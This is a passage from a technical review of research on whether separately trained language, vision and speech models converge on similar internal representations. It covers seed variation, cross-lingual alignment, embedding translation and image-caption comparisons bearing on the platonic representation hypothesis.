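Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured it in the Pythia models, which all trained on The Pile. They took five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights), and five seeds of each. Instead of representations they compared predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities *p* and *q* for the next token:

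divergence = Σ *p*(s) log [*p*(s) / *q*(s)],

where the sum runs over every possible token *s*. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 positions in text held back from training, and found four phases.

| Training step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 16 | All models give every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | The models learn how common each token is, and become much more alike |
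| 256 to 2,000 | They begin to use context, and become much less alike |
| From 2,000 | They slowly become more alike again, the larger ones faster |

The smallest models never became more similar again, and ended training about as far apart as they began. Every model's predictions improved throughout training, even in the third phase, when models of the same size were becoming less similar. Getting better at the task and becoming more alike are therefore separate processes, at least within a training run.

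The final phase is relevant to the argument from size because the larger models converged more even though all the models had the same documents available. Similarity can therefore rise with size even when only the seed differs, perhaps because larger models fit their shared corpus more closely.

The models' predictions also ended up more similar for function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, than for verbs, adjectives and nouns like "dog" and "wolf". On rare tokens, their predictions ended up further apart than they started. These results don't necessarily apply to internal representations, which can remain dissimilar even when two models make nearly the same predictions.

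### Adding a language and separating the documents

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used seed variation as a baseline in an experiment on bilingual language models. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, with the same architecture, training recipe and source of English text. Some models learned only English, and the others also learned one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and Persian. They then tested whether the second language changed how a model represented English concepts, for example by moving "wedding dress" along a line from red to white.

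They first fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two models on 3,000 common English words. With the rotation fixed, they measured how far apart the two models placed 1,000 other concepts along 50 such contrasts. From this they subtracted ordinary seed variation:

excess disagreement = disagreement between an English-only and a bilingual model − average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds.

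A bilingual model might differ because it was trained on less English or because it was trained for longer, so the researchers matched the amount of English in one comparison and the length of training in the other. They ran each comparison twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with no English documents in common. The table gives the median excess across the eight languages.

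| What the two models had in equal amounts | Same English documents | Separate English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Training on English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Training in total | 0.53 | 0.32 |

All four medians are above zero, so the second language had an effect beyond seed variation. If shared documents were making the models similar, training them on separate documents should have increased their disagreement. Disagreement rose by 0.02 in one comparison and fell by 0.21 in the other, and the direction of the change varied by language. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sharing English documents doesn't account for the difference between bilingual and English-only models. Each bilingual condition had only one seed, so some of the variation between results may be chance.

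The differences also look larger in the contrasts than in the nearest neighbours. In the comparisons with shared documents, disagreement about each concept's 25 nearest neighbours exceeded seed variation by only 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016. A second language evidently shifted concepts in particular directions without much changing which concepts were close together. Documents also had little effect on neighbours. When the researchers translated the concepts into each model's second language and repeated the test, separating the English documents changed the median neighbour overlap by at most 0.028.

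This is good evidence against a strong shared-documents explanation for small models. But the separate English documents came from one source, as in the experiments with divided datasets, so the shared-description explanation could still be correct.

Speech models can be trained on data with less overlap, because recordings in French and German share neither documents nor words. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognisers on French, German or English and compared them using RSA on 500 recordings that none had trained on. Pairs trained on the same language with different seeds gave an upper reference level for similarity, and pairs trained on different languages gave a lower one. The gap can't be attributed to language alone, since two models of the same language presumably also trained on many of the same recordings.

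The researchers were mainly interested in models that changed language partway through training, as a child adopted abroad does. A model that switched from German to French soon lost its ability to recognise German. But late in training, its early layers were still more similar to a German model's than a purely French model's were, by 8.3% on average (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%). Models that switched from English to French also showed greater similarity to a German model, averaging 6.3%, so part of the effect probably reflects sounds that English and German share.

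The trace affected later learning, as the switched models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the switched models' earliest layers with those of a model that had not been trained on that language. If language models behave the same way, two of them could be similar partly because they shared data early in training, even after long training on separate data. A researcher who checks only the data from the latest stage of training would miss this early overlap.

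### Training objective against training data

Training networks from scratch gives researchers control, but the cost keeps the networks small. Researchers can instead group large existing models by how their developers trained them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) did this with 64 vision models and 23 sets of test images.

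They calculated CKA for every pair of models on each set, which gives 2,016 scores per set. Then they checked whether the most similar pairs on one set were also the most similar on another. The correlation between the scores on two sets averaged 0.756, so the order was largely stable, but how stable it was depended on the training objective. It was most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least stable between models trained on labelled categories and models trained to match images with captions. The caption-trained models had the highest similarity to one another, whatever their architecture.

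Training data seemed to matter less than the objective, but Ciernik and colleagues warn that the two are correlated in these models. Only caption-trained models used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, learned from labels. Comparing objectives therefore often means comparing datasets too. The strong similarity among caption-trained models supports the shared-design explanation if the objective caused it, and the shared-description explanation if the captions did.

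The study also grouped training sets mainly by size, which doesn't measure how many images two models had in common. The effect of data was weak only for large, varied collections. Models trained on less diverse images showed noticeably different patterns of similarity.

Its results on capability are firmer, because they don't depend on separating the effects of data and objective. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity, but on single-subject datasets, such as flowers, the models that performed well were nearly always similar. The researchers conclude that the platonic representation hypothesis holds for only some kinds of test image.

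For language models, the nearest equivalent is a study of fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) mapped many fine-tuned models by the probabilities they gave to text. The models grouped by family rather than by fine-tuning corpus, and increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 20,000 moved them only slightly on the map. Models in a family share both architecture and pretraining data, so the map can't show which of the two makes them group together.

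Isolating the effect of the training data requires language models that differ only in their pretraining corpus. DataDecide is a suite of such models, and comparing their representations would show how much the choice of corpus affects them when the model design is fixed. If two of the corpora came from Common Crawl, researchers would still have to search them for nearly identical documents before interpreting a high similarity between the models' representations.

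## Comparing language models that share no text

An English model and a Hindi model train on different pages, apart from stray passages in the wrong language. Comparing them is a natural experiment on whether shared documents explain similar representations, because language already divides the documents. If similarity came only from shared pages, the two models' representations should have very little in common.

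### Matching word vectors across languages

Researchers found this kind of similarity in word vectors before large language models. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained English and Spanish word vectors separately and plotted the words for the numbers one to five and for some animals. After they rotated the plots by hand, the words had much the same arrangement in both languages.

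They then tested whether a single map could carry one vocabulary onto the other. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, looked up their translations with Google Translate, and searched for the matrix *W* with the lowest value of

Σ ‖*W x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the vector of a word and *z*ᵢ the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by *W* and chose the nearest word in the other language. On the next 1,000 words, this gave exactly the right answer for 33% of words from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Looking for words with similar spellings gave 13% and 5%. With several billion words of news to train on, the result for Spanish rose to 53%.

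Mikolov and colleagues describe the relationship between the two sets of vectors as "a rotation and scaling", although their method allowed any linear map. They attribute this relationship to concepts that all languages share because those concepts are grounded in the real world. One example is that a cat is an animal smaller than a dog. This shared-world explanation came eleven years before the platonic representation hypothesis. But the larger English and Spanish collections both came from Google News, so they probably covered many of the same events in the same journalistic style.

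### When the matching fails

A later method needed no dictionary. One network rotates the English vectors while a second is trained to distinguish them from the Spanish ones. When the second network fails, the two sets of vectors overlap, and the method uses the closest pairs of words as a provisional dictionary to refine the rotation. This can work only if the two sets of vectors form similar shapes.

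In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested the method on more languages. They also tried starting from words spelled the same in both languages. The table shows how often each version found a correct translation.

| Language pair | No dictionary | Starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 82% | 83% |
| English–Polish | 47% | 53% |
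| English–Hungarian | 45% | 47% |
| English–Turkish | 33% | 39% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 30% | 24% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28% |
| English–Estonian | 0% | 31% |

Both columns use the same vectors, so the near-zero scores for Greek, Finnish and Estonian mostly reflect a failed search. The vectors for these three languages did share structure with the English ones, since a few identical words were enough to find it. The method without a dictionary also worked for them in about one run in ten. Still, the English and Finnish vectors evidently match much less well than the English and Spanish ones.

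Subject matter had a large effect too. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on equal amounts of text from Wikipedia, the proceedings of the European Parliament and medical documents. For English and Spanish, the method without a dictionary worked well when both texts came from the same domain and almost never when they didn't. Using identical spellings again fixed many of the failures, so a change of subject weakens the match without destroying it. The method also failed for English and Spanish when the two sets of vectors were trained with different algorithms, as the shared-design explanation would predict.

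The earlier successes had mostly relied on vectors trained on Wikipedia, which Søgaard and colleagues call "a near-parallel corpus". Its language editions cover many of the same subjects, even though they share no sentences.

### Transformers trained on one language each

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding test on transformers in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used a family of small models from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), each trained on a single language. The models have the same architecture but separate vocabularies, and each was trained on about the same amount of content, adjusted for how many bytes its language needs to express it. The main comparison covers the 36 pairs formed by Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish.

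For each pair, Zhou and colleagues ran sentences through one model and their translations through the other, and calculated CKA at the last layer. On FLORES, a standard set of translated sentences, CKA averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. The calibration formula of Gröger and colleagues, with 0.17 as the chance threshold, gives about 0.73, so chance contributes little to the score. Three other sets of translations gave similar results. Single words were less similar than whole sentences, with a CKA of 0.38 between words and their translations in context, compared with 0.03 after shuffling.

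A sentence and its translation also have similar lengths and often contain the same numerals, which could make even untrained models' representations somewhat similar. The best evidence that training produced the similarity is that it grew with the amount of training data. The Goldfish models come in versions trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text, and the CKA for matching sentences rose at every step while the shuffled score stayed low. The models also became larger between 10 and 100 megabytes, but the other two steps changed only the amount of data.

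The result also holds for five larger models from separate research groups, with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. They cover English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, and their average CKA was 0.71, against 0.18 after shuffling. The English and Chinese models have the same architecture, but this seems to have made little difference. The Chinese model's CKA was 0.70 with the English model, 0.70 with the Italian one and 0.69 with the Portuguese one. After subtracting the shuffled scores, its score with the English model is the highest, but by 0.05 or less.

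### Moving a fact from one model to another

CKA measures how similar two sets of vectors are but doesn't provide a map between them. To find one, Zhou and colleagues fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair of Goldfish models on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other model was its translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. Maps that could also stretch or bend the space reached only 81%, although they brought the vectors closer together on average.

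The match is far from exact. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the mismatch in a middle layer after rotation was still between 0.79 and 0.93 times the size of the target vectors. A sentence therefore ends up nearer to its translation than to other sentences, but not very near to it. Gröger and colleagues similarly found that models agree more on neighbours than on distances. The imperfect match also fits Ziyin and Chuang's prediction that a difference in labels breaks the perfect match.

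Zhou and colleagues then tested whether rotated vectors from one model affect another model's answers:

1. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and recorded its vectors at the word "France".
2. They rotated these vectors with the maps they had already fitted.
3. They ran the German model on the same kind of sentence about another country, such as Italy, and replaced its vectors at the country's name with the rotated ones.
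4. They checked whether the German model now gave "Paris" a higher probability than before.

The probability rose in 85% of 870 cases. It rose in 98% when the replacement came from the German model's own vectors for France, and in about half when the replacement was random. Unrotated English vectors did worse than random ones. With French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models included, the probability rose in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% for each model's own vectors.

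The 85% figure counts any increase in the probability of "Paris", however small. The paper describes this as flipping the German model's prediction, but "Paris" may not have become the most likely answer in all of those cases. For each language, the researchers also chose the starting layer that best separated the results from the controls, which may have raised the figures a little. Even so, the rotation they had fitted on ordinary sentences worked on a new task without adjustment.

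### What separate languages still share

Monolingual training sets usually contain some text in other languages, so Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus with a program that identifies languages. At most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora were confidently English. Even in the largest training sets, this amounts to about one megabyte, which is less than the whole training set of the smallest models. Pages that appear in both corpora therefore can't explain the result. (The check did not cover the five larger models, so the conclusion is less secure for them.)

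A language check can't detect translations, however. Chang and colleagues' sources include the web corpus OSCAR, Wikipedia, Bible translations and collections of sentences compiled for machine translation, so a French model and a German one may have trained on translations of the same chapter or press release. One of the collections, Tatoeba, is also among the four test sets. This overlap probably didn't affect the main result, because Chang and colleagues kept FLORES out of the training data. For 98% of the languages they checked, they found fewer than ten of its roughly 2,000 sentences in the corpus.

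Leino and Tiedemann (2026) studied translated text in bilingual models, but their results provide little evidence about whether translations make separately trained models similar. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, they trained four models on English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text. The similarity between English sentences and their Finnish translations was about the same in all four. To keep the subject matter constant, they took 5% of every model's text from the same translation collections. They varied how often a sentence appeared beside its translation, which never happens in a monolingual corpus. A bilingual model also uses one set of weights for both languages, which could produce similarity that separate models would lack.

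Even without translation, texts in different languages cover many of the same subjects. An encyclopaedia article about Tokyo will mention Japan and its government in any language, and newspapers in Paris and Delhi report many of the same elections. Søgaard and colleagues' results with parliamentary and medical texts suggest that shared subject matter can make a large difference.

Of the properties Zhou and colleagues tested, grammatical distance best predicted CKA across the 36 language pairs. Languages with more different grammars tended to have less similar models (rank correlation −0.64). The English and German models had a CKA of 0.82, while the Chinese and Arabic models had a CKA of 0.64. Better models also tended to be more similar, with a correlation of −0.43 between CKA and how badly the two models predicted text.

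The shared-world explanation predicts the effect of model quality but gives no obvious reason for an effect of grammar, since speakers of Chinese and Arabic live in the same world. The shared-description explanation can account for the effect of grammar, because languages with similar grammars divide a thought into words in similar ways. But grammatical distance is also related to ancestry and geography, and neighbouring languages probably share more translated text and news. The two correlations also don't show that grammar matters more than quality in general. All nine models had the same size and amount of data, so their quality varied much less than it does between a 5-megabyte model and a 1,000-megabyte one.

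The monolingual comparison rules out literally shared documents as the main cause of this similarity. The cause could still be documents that are translations of each other, and the shared-description and shared-world explanations also remain possible. A common training objective may be necessary for the similarity, but a model's design alone contains no information about which German sentence has the same meaning as an English one. A stricter test would train transformers on text about different subjects, as Søgaard and colleagues did with earlier models. If a French model trained only on parliamentary debates still matched a German one trained only on medical documents, translations and common topics would be much less plausible causes.

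### Translating between models without paired examples

A second line of research keeps the language the same and removes the paired examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for purposes such as search. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from one model and a million from another, all from different passages, and learns to translate between them. It trains a translating network to meet three conditions:

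- The translated vectors should be indistinguishable from the second model's real ones.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, build on the language model BERT. Their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, presumably because they started from the same trained weights. Pairs built on different models are more informative. For these, vec2vec's translation of a passage's vector was closest to the correct vector, out of 8,192 candidates, between 82% and 100% of the time.

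Jha and colleagues take this as support for a stronger platonic hypothesis, in which networks with the same objective and type of data "converge to a universal latent space" that a translator can find without paired examples. The translator was trained on two sets of passages with no overlap, but if shared text made the embedding models similar, that text was in the models' own training data, which almost certainly overlapped. GTR, one of the models, builds on T5, which was trained on C4, and BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia. The test passages also came largely from Wikipedia. The shared-documents explanation therefore predicts the result about as well as the platonic hypothesis does.

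On medical records, the success rate for models with different origins fell to between 1% and 60%. The models' representations could be less similar for text that is rare on the web, or the translator could be weak on medical records because it was trained only on questions and answers from Wikipedia. Training a new translator on medical records would help tell these explanations apart.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or beat vec2vec's results with a much simpler method, which needs about 60,000 vectors and runs on an ordinary processor. It groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another. It then fits a rotation to these matches and refines it, allowing small departures from an exact rotation. The elaborate network in vec2vec therefore seems to have been learning something close to a rotation.

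The simpler method also shows more clearly what replaces the missing pairs. Dar assumes that both sets of sentences come from the same overall distribution, so the method still needs common content even though it doesn't need paired examples. If one set has a cluster about football between clusters about tennis and stadiums, the other should have a similar cluster in a similar position. The dictionary-free method failed when Søgaard and colleagues combined parliamentary and medical texts because those texts didn't meet this condition.

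The same caution applies to comparisons between architectures. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi et al., 2026) compared four transformers with Mamba, a language model that compresses everything it has processed into a fixed-size state instead of looking back at earlier words. On two sets of short English texts, a text had the same nearest neighbour in two models 32% and 41% of the time, which is 50 to 65 times the chance rate. After the researchers rotated all five models' representations into a common space, a text's vector from one model was closest, among 32 candidates, to the same text's vector from another model in 91% to 93% of cases. The models' middle layers and their representations of mathematical notation matched much less well.

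Different architectures can therefore organise English text in similar ways, but these models were not trained on separate data. All four pairs that included Mamba shared fewer nearest neighbours than any pair of transformers. One of these four was Mamba and Pythia, which both trained on The Pile and should be unusually similar if shared documents explain the resemblance. Architecture evidently mattered more than the common corpus on this measure. On another measure, which allowed any linear map between two models, the pairs with Mamba were no longer the least similar.

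### Numbers as a test case

Researchers can compare models trained on ordinary text with models trained only on sums by looking at how each represents numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that language models give to the numbers from 0 to 999, looking for components that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. They found components with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they tested, including transformers, Mamba and older word vectors.

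The same periods also appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than nearby ones. Two models could therefore show the same pattern just because both reflect these frequencies.

Fu and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test. They checked whether a simple linear classifier could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from its vector. For division by 10, the remainder is the last digit. A periodic pattern is necessary for this but not sufficient, as they prove with an example. Write each number as 10*m* + *r*, where *r* is its last digit, and place it on a line at the position

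*Ar* + *Bm*.

The strength of the period-10 pattern depends only on *A*. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.001, all numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.1, and the last digit is easy to read. If *B* is 1, they range from 3 to 102 and overlap with numbers with other endings, although the pattern is just as strong.

Trained networks differed in this way. The researchers trained several architectures, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They scored the classifier from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. On the last digit, a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer design without standard attention, scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, scored about zero, even though its pattern with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. With added connections that let information skip layers,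 the LSTM also learned the structure. Training on identical documents was therefore not enough to give the networks the same usable representation of numbers.

To find out which parts of the data mattered, Fu and colleagues altered the text and trained the transformer again.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72 |
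| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

The periodic pattern remained after every change, including the last. Whether the last digit could be read depended on which words and other numbers appeared near each number, and no single source of this information accounted for the whole effect. This agrees with Karkada and colleagues' work on months, in which many different words carried the same seasonal pattern. It also suggests that two models could learn this structure from separate documents if people use numbers in similar ways in both.

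Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition, so the models shared no text with language models. The sums used numbers of up to nine digits, which the models processed in blocks of three. The models' vectors also encoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and its sum fitted into a single block, this structure did not appear, and the representations varied with the random seed and the training algorithm. The longer sums forced the models to calculate each block separately and carry the rest, so the task and the way it was written produced the structure.

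The periods depend on how people write numbers. In a further experiment with six-digit sums in base 15, the models' vectors encoded remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. Addition works the same way in any base, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain a preference for ten. Models that share no documents can therefore learn the same structure even when it comes partly from a human convention, as the shared-description explanation predicts.

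## Comparing image models with language models

Language models trained on different languages could still be similar because of shared habits of description in writing. An image model that has never processed a word seems to avoid this problem, since its pixel colours have no element in common with a language model's tokens. If both models represent dogs and wolves as similar, copied text can't be the direct cause, and the most obvious thing they share is a world that contains dogs and wolves. This is why the comparison between image models and language models has seemed the strongest evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis.

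### The test on captioned pictures

Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia through image models and the pictures' captions through three families of language models: BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA (an open reproduction of LLaMA). They calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 10 for every combination of layers and kept the highest.

Language models that predicted web text better had higher scores with image models, and the relationship was close to linear. Better image models also had higher scores with language models. CLIP, an image model trained on pictures with their captions, scored highest, and its scores fell after further training on ImageNet categories. But the rise also appeared with DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, so it doesn't depend on captions in the image model's training.

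The highest score was about 0.16, which means that the two models' lists of ten neighbours shared an average of 1.6 items, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the large gap between 0.16 and a perfect score is noise or a sign of major differences.

They also tested whether fuller captions raise the similarity score. They took a collection of pictures with very detailed descriptions and had a language model, Llama 3, summarise each description at several lengths. The average similarity between image and language models rose with caption length. This fits their formal argument, which assumes that a picture and its text contain the same information, because longer captions leave out less of the picture and so come closer to meeting that assumption.

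The choice of pictures also affects the similarity score. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, used the same 1,024 pairs and four large image models. They rotated the models' representations into a common space and measured how far apart the models placed each picture. Similarity with language models was up to twice as high for pictures on which the image models agreed as for the others. The researchers don't identify what those pictures have in common. If they are mostly clear photographs of familiar things, a similarity score will partly depend on how many such photographs the test set contains.

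### Searching among millions of pictures

If a test set contains only two lighthouses, both models will probably match them as nearest neighbours, even if the models would rank a thousand lighthouses quite differently. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues examined this problem in *Back into Plato's Cave*. After removing duplicate pictures and captions, they searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 Wikipedia items in much larger collections, up to a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION. The table gives the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA.

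| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 pairs | Among 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With more candidates, each model finds closer neighbours, but usually not the same ones. For a photograph of a car, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same make of car. Most of the shared neighbours that remained in the large collections were near-copies that the duplicate filter had missed.

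A score of 0.008 is still far above the score expected by chance, which is less than one in a million here. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would have the same neighbours however many candidates there were, so a score near 1% shows only partial agreement.

To check whether the score falls in large collections for any two models, the researchers compared models that process the same type of data. With one neighbour, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These figures should be compared with the second row of the table, not the first.

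They also come from pairs within one model family, which have nearly the same design and presumably the same training data, so any of the four explanations would predict high scores. DINOv2 and CLIP are a fairer control because they differ in training method. Their score was lower but also fairly stable. No same-type pair's score fell by more than about half as the collection grew, whereas the one-neighbour score between image and language models fell by a factor of about 50. The steep fall is therefore specific to comparisons between types of data.

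When each model's neighbours were the closest 1% of the collection, or 10,000 items out of a million, the share of neighbours the models had in common was about the same at every collection size. The original test also used about 1%, with ten neighbours out of 1,024. Its score therefore measured whether the models placed an item in the same broad neighbourhood, such as buildings by the sea, and not whether they agreed on the most similar lighthouse.

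The link with language-model quality also depends on the number of neighbours. Among a million Wikipedia pairs, better language models no longer scored clearly higher with ten neighbours, but they did with 10,000.

Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other causes of the fall. It persisted when they searched again for the best layers at each size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words written by Google's Gemini raised all the scores, but the fall remained. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with a video model and a sound model, on up to 100,000 items.

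A related experiment is weaker evidence against convergence. The researchers took pictures with several valid captions, and captions with several valid pictures, and gradually added these alternatives to the data. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. CKA and RSA on the same representations hardly changed. The image model's nearest neighbours became other pictures for the same caption, which the language model could not match because it had only one copy of that caption. Koepke and colleagues accept that this fall is a limitation of the score.

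### Whether newer language models continue the trend

The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that similarity will keep rising as language models improve. To test this, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to 19 models from the original study, relating each model's benchmark result to its similarity with DINOv2. They then checked how well the line predicted 36 newer models:

fit = 1 − (squared error of the line / squared error of guessing the newer models' average).

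A fit of 1 would be perfect, and a negative fit means that the line predicts worse than the average does.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Fit for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logic | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, newer models' capability exceeded the range covered by the old line, but they were no more similar to DINOv2. When similarity was measured with calibrated RSA or CKA instead of shared neighbours, the fit was negative on all six benchmarks. Newer models with only pretraining also did not follow the line, so fine-tuning for conversation or reasoning doesn't explain the result.

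Two features of the test could have produced a plateau even if the hypothesis were right. First, the image models stayed the same while the language models improved, which may have limited how high the similarity could go. Second, the test used the original Wikipedia captions, which are short. Koepke and colleagues found that even language models from different families agreed less with one another on these captions than on longer ones. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that the trend continues for newer models when the captions are informative enough. The plateau is therefore good evidence about short captions, but not yet about language models in general.

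### Broad and fine agreement

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, whose photographs have category labels, to find out what image and language models represent similarly. They had Gemini write captions of several lengths for each photograph. They then compared the image model DINOv2 with 12 language models, using the similarity between pairs of image models as a ceiling, and calibrated all scores against shuffled pairs.

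| Score | Image–language similarity as a share of the image–image ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA within one category | 77–85% |

CKA and RSA differ so much because they weight different parts of a representation differently. The researchers ranked the directions in which each model's vectors vary, from strongest to weakest, and recalculated the scores with only the strongest ones. The top three accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with those three alone, but fell to 0.55 with all directions included. Between two image models or two language models, including all directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02.

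Image models agree with each other about the weaker directions, and so do language models, so these directions are not noise. However, the two groups arrange this finer structure differently. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but differ in their detailed organisation. The table does not fit this conclusion neatly, because agreement within a category is closer to its ceiling than agreement over all photographs. But each percentage has its own ceiling, and two image models may also agree less within a category.

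*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) offers a possible reason for this pattern. It assumes that both language and images have a hidden hierarchy, and it models different languages as sharing rules at the upper levels but having their own at the lower ones. Systems trained on such data would represent broad distinctions similarly and fine ones differently. The theory doesn't establish whether the upper levels reflect kinds of things in the world or the categories people use to describe it.

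### Does unequal information explain the gap?

Huh and colleagues anticipated that image and language models might not match fully, because text can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse and a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech. They suggest that how similar two models can become is limited by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. They add that this limit "might or might not be practically important".

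Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested the cap directly. They made artificial data in which two networks receive partly different inputs:

first input = [shared features, features only the first network receives]

second input = [shared features, features only the second network receives].

Both networks learned to predict the same label, which depended on a fixed number of features. The researchers varied how many of those features the two inputs shared. As more of the necessary information became unique to one input, the highest CKA of any pair of networks fell. Larger networks helped when most of the information was shared, even if the second input encoded it in a complicated way, but they helped much less when a lot of it was unique.

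The researchers then repeated the comparison on the Wikipedia pairs, using DINOv2 and large language models. They deleted some of the characters in each caption and replaced some of the pixels in each picture with random values. The highest similarity fell as the damage increased. This result is harder to interpret, because a caption with missing characters contains less information but is also unlike the text that a language model trained on. The artificial data don't have this problem, and they support the claim that similarity is capped.

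Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also found that similarity stops predicting performance when a task depends mostly on information found in only one of the inputs. A network that has to use such information may do better by becoming less similar to the other network, so a lack of convergence doesn't always mean that a model is weak.

The cap is central to a disagreement between Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros. Isola is the senior author of the original hypothesis paper, and Efros has advised three of its four authors and co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*. Efros told Quanta Magazine that the pictures and captions in the Wikipedia set contain very similar information by design, whereas most data is hard to translate from one form to another. He gave the example that people visit art museums even though they could read the catalogue. Efros thinks the differences between models are more informative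 than the similarities.

Isola accepts that researchers could test any picture or sentence and that no single paper will settle the issue, but finds the cases where models converge more compelling than those where they may not. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," Isola told the magazine. In Isola's view, identifying what models have in common explains more than listing their differences.

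These positions differ partly over what to study, since a shared broad structure can be real and worth explaining even if most fine details differ. They conflict over the stronger claim that models are approaching one representation. Koepke and colleagues found that similarity between image and language models rose with caption length at first, but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words, well below the similarity between two image models. If missing information were the only obstacle, similarity should have kept rising as captions became more complete, so they infer that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information rather than from a lack of it.

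That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Even 500 words leave out most of a photograph's exact shapes and textures, and Gemini may omit the same kinds of detail at every length. The language model's representation of a caption is also an average over its tokens, which could blur the details that longer captions add. A better test would be whether someone could reconstruct the picture from the text. Koepke and colleagues propose a version for future work, in which one system turns an image into text and another turns the text back into an image.

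*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to a different step in the original argument. It argues that even if models do converge, this doesn't establish that they represent a single underlying reality. It considers a more modest reading defensible: models may converge on the structure that generates their observations. On this reading, that structure could include human habits of photography and writing as well as the objects themselves.

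### How web data could connect pictures and words

Koepke and colleagues describe the broad agreement between image and language models as "expected from overlapping internet data", but their experiments don't test this explanation. They varied the test items, the captions, the similarity scores and the choice of models. They did not vary any model's training data or measure how much of it came from the same web pages. Their experiments therefore can't distinguish agreement caused by shared data from agreement caused by the world that the data describes.

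Shared web data is still a plausible explanation, because one web page can supply a captioned photograph to an image collection such as LAION and an article to a language model's training set. The image model's pixels and the language model's tokens are then different data from the same page.

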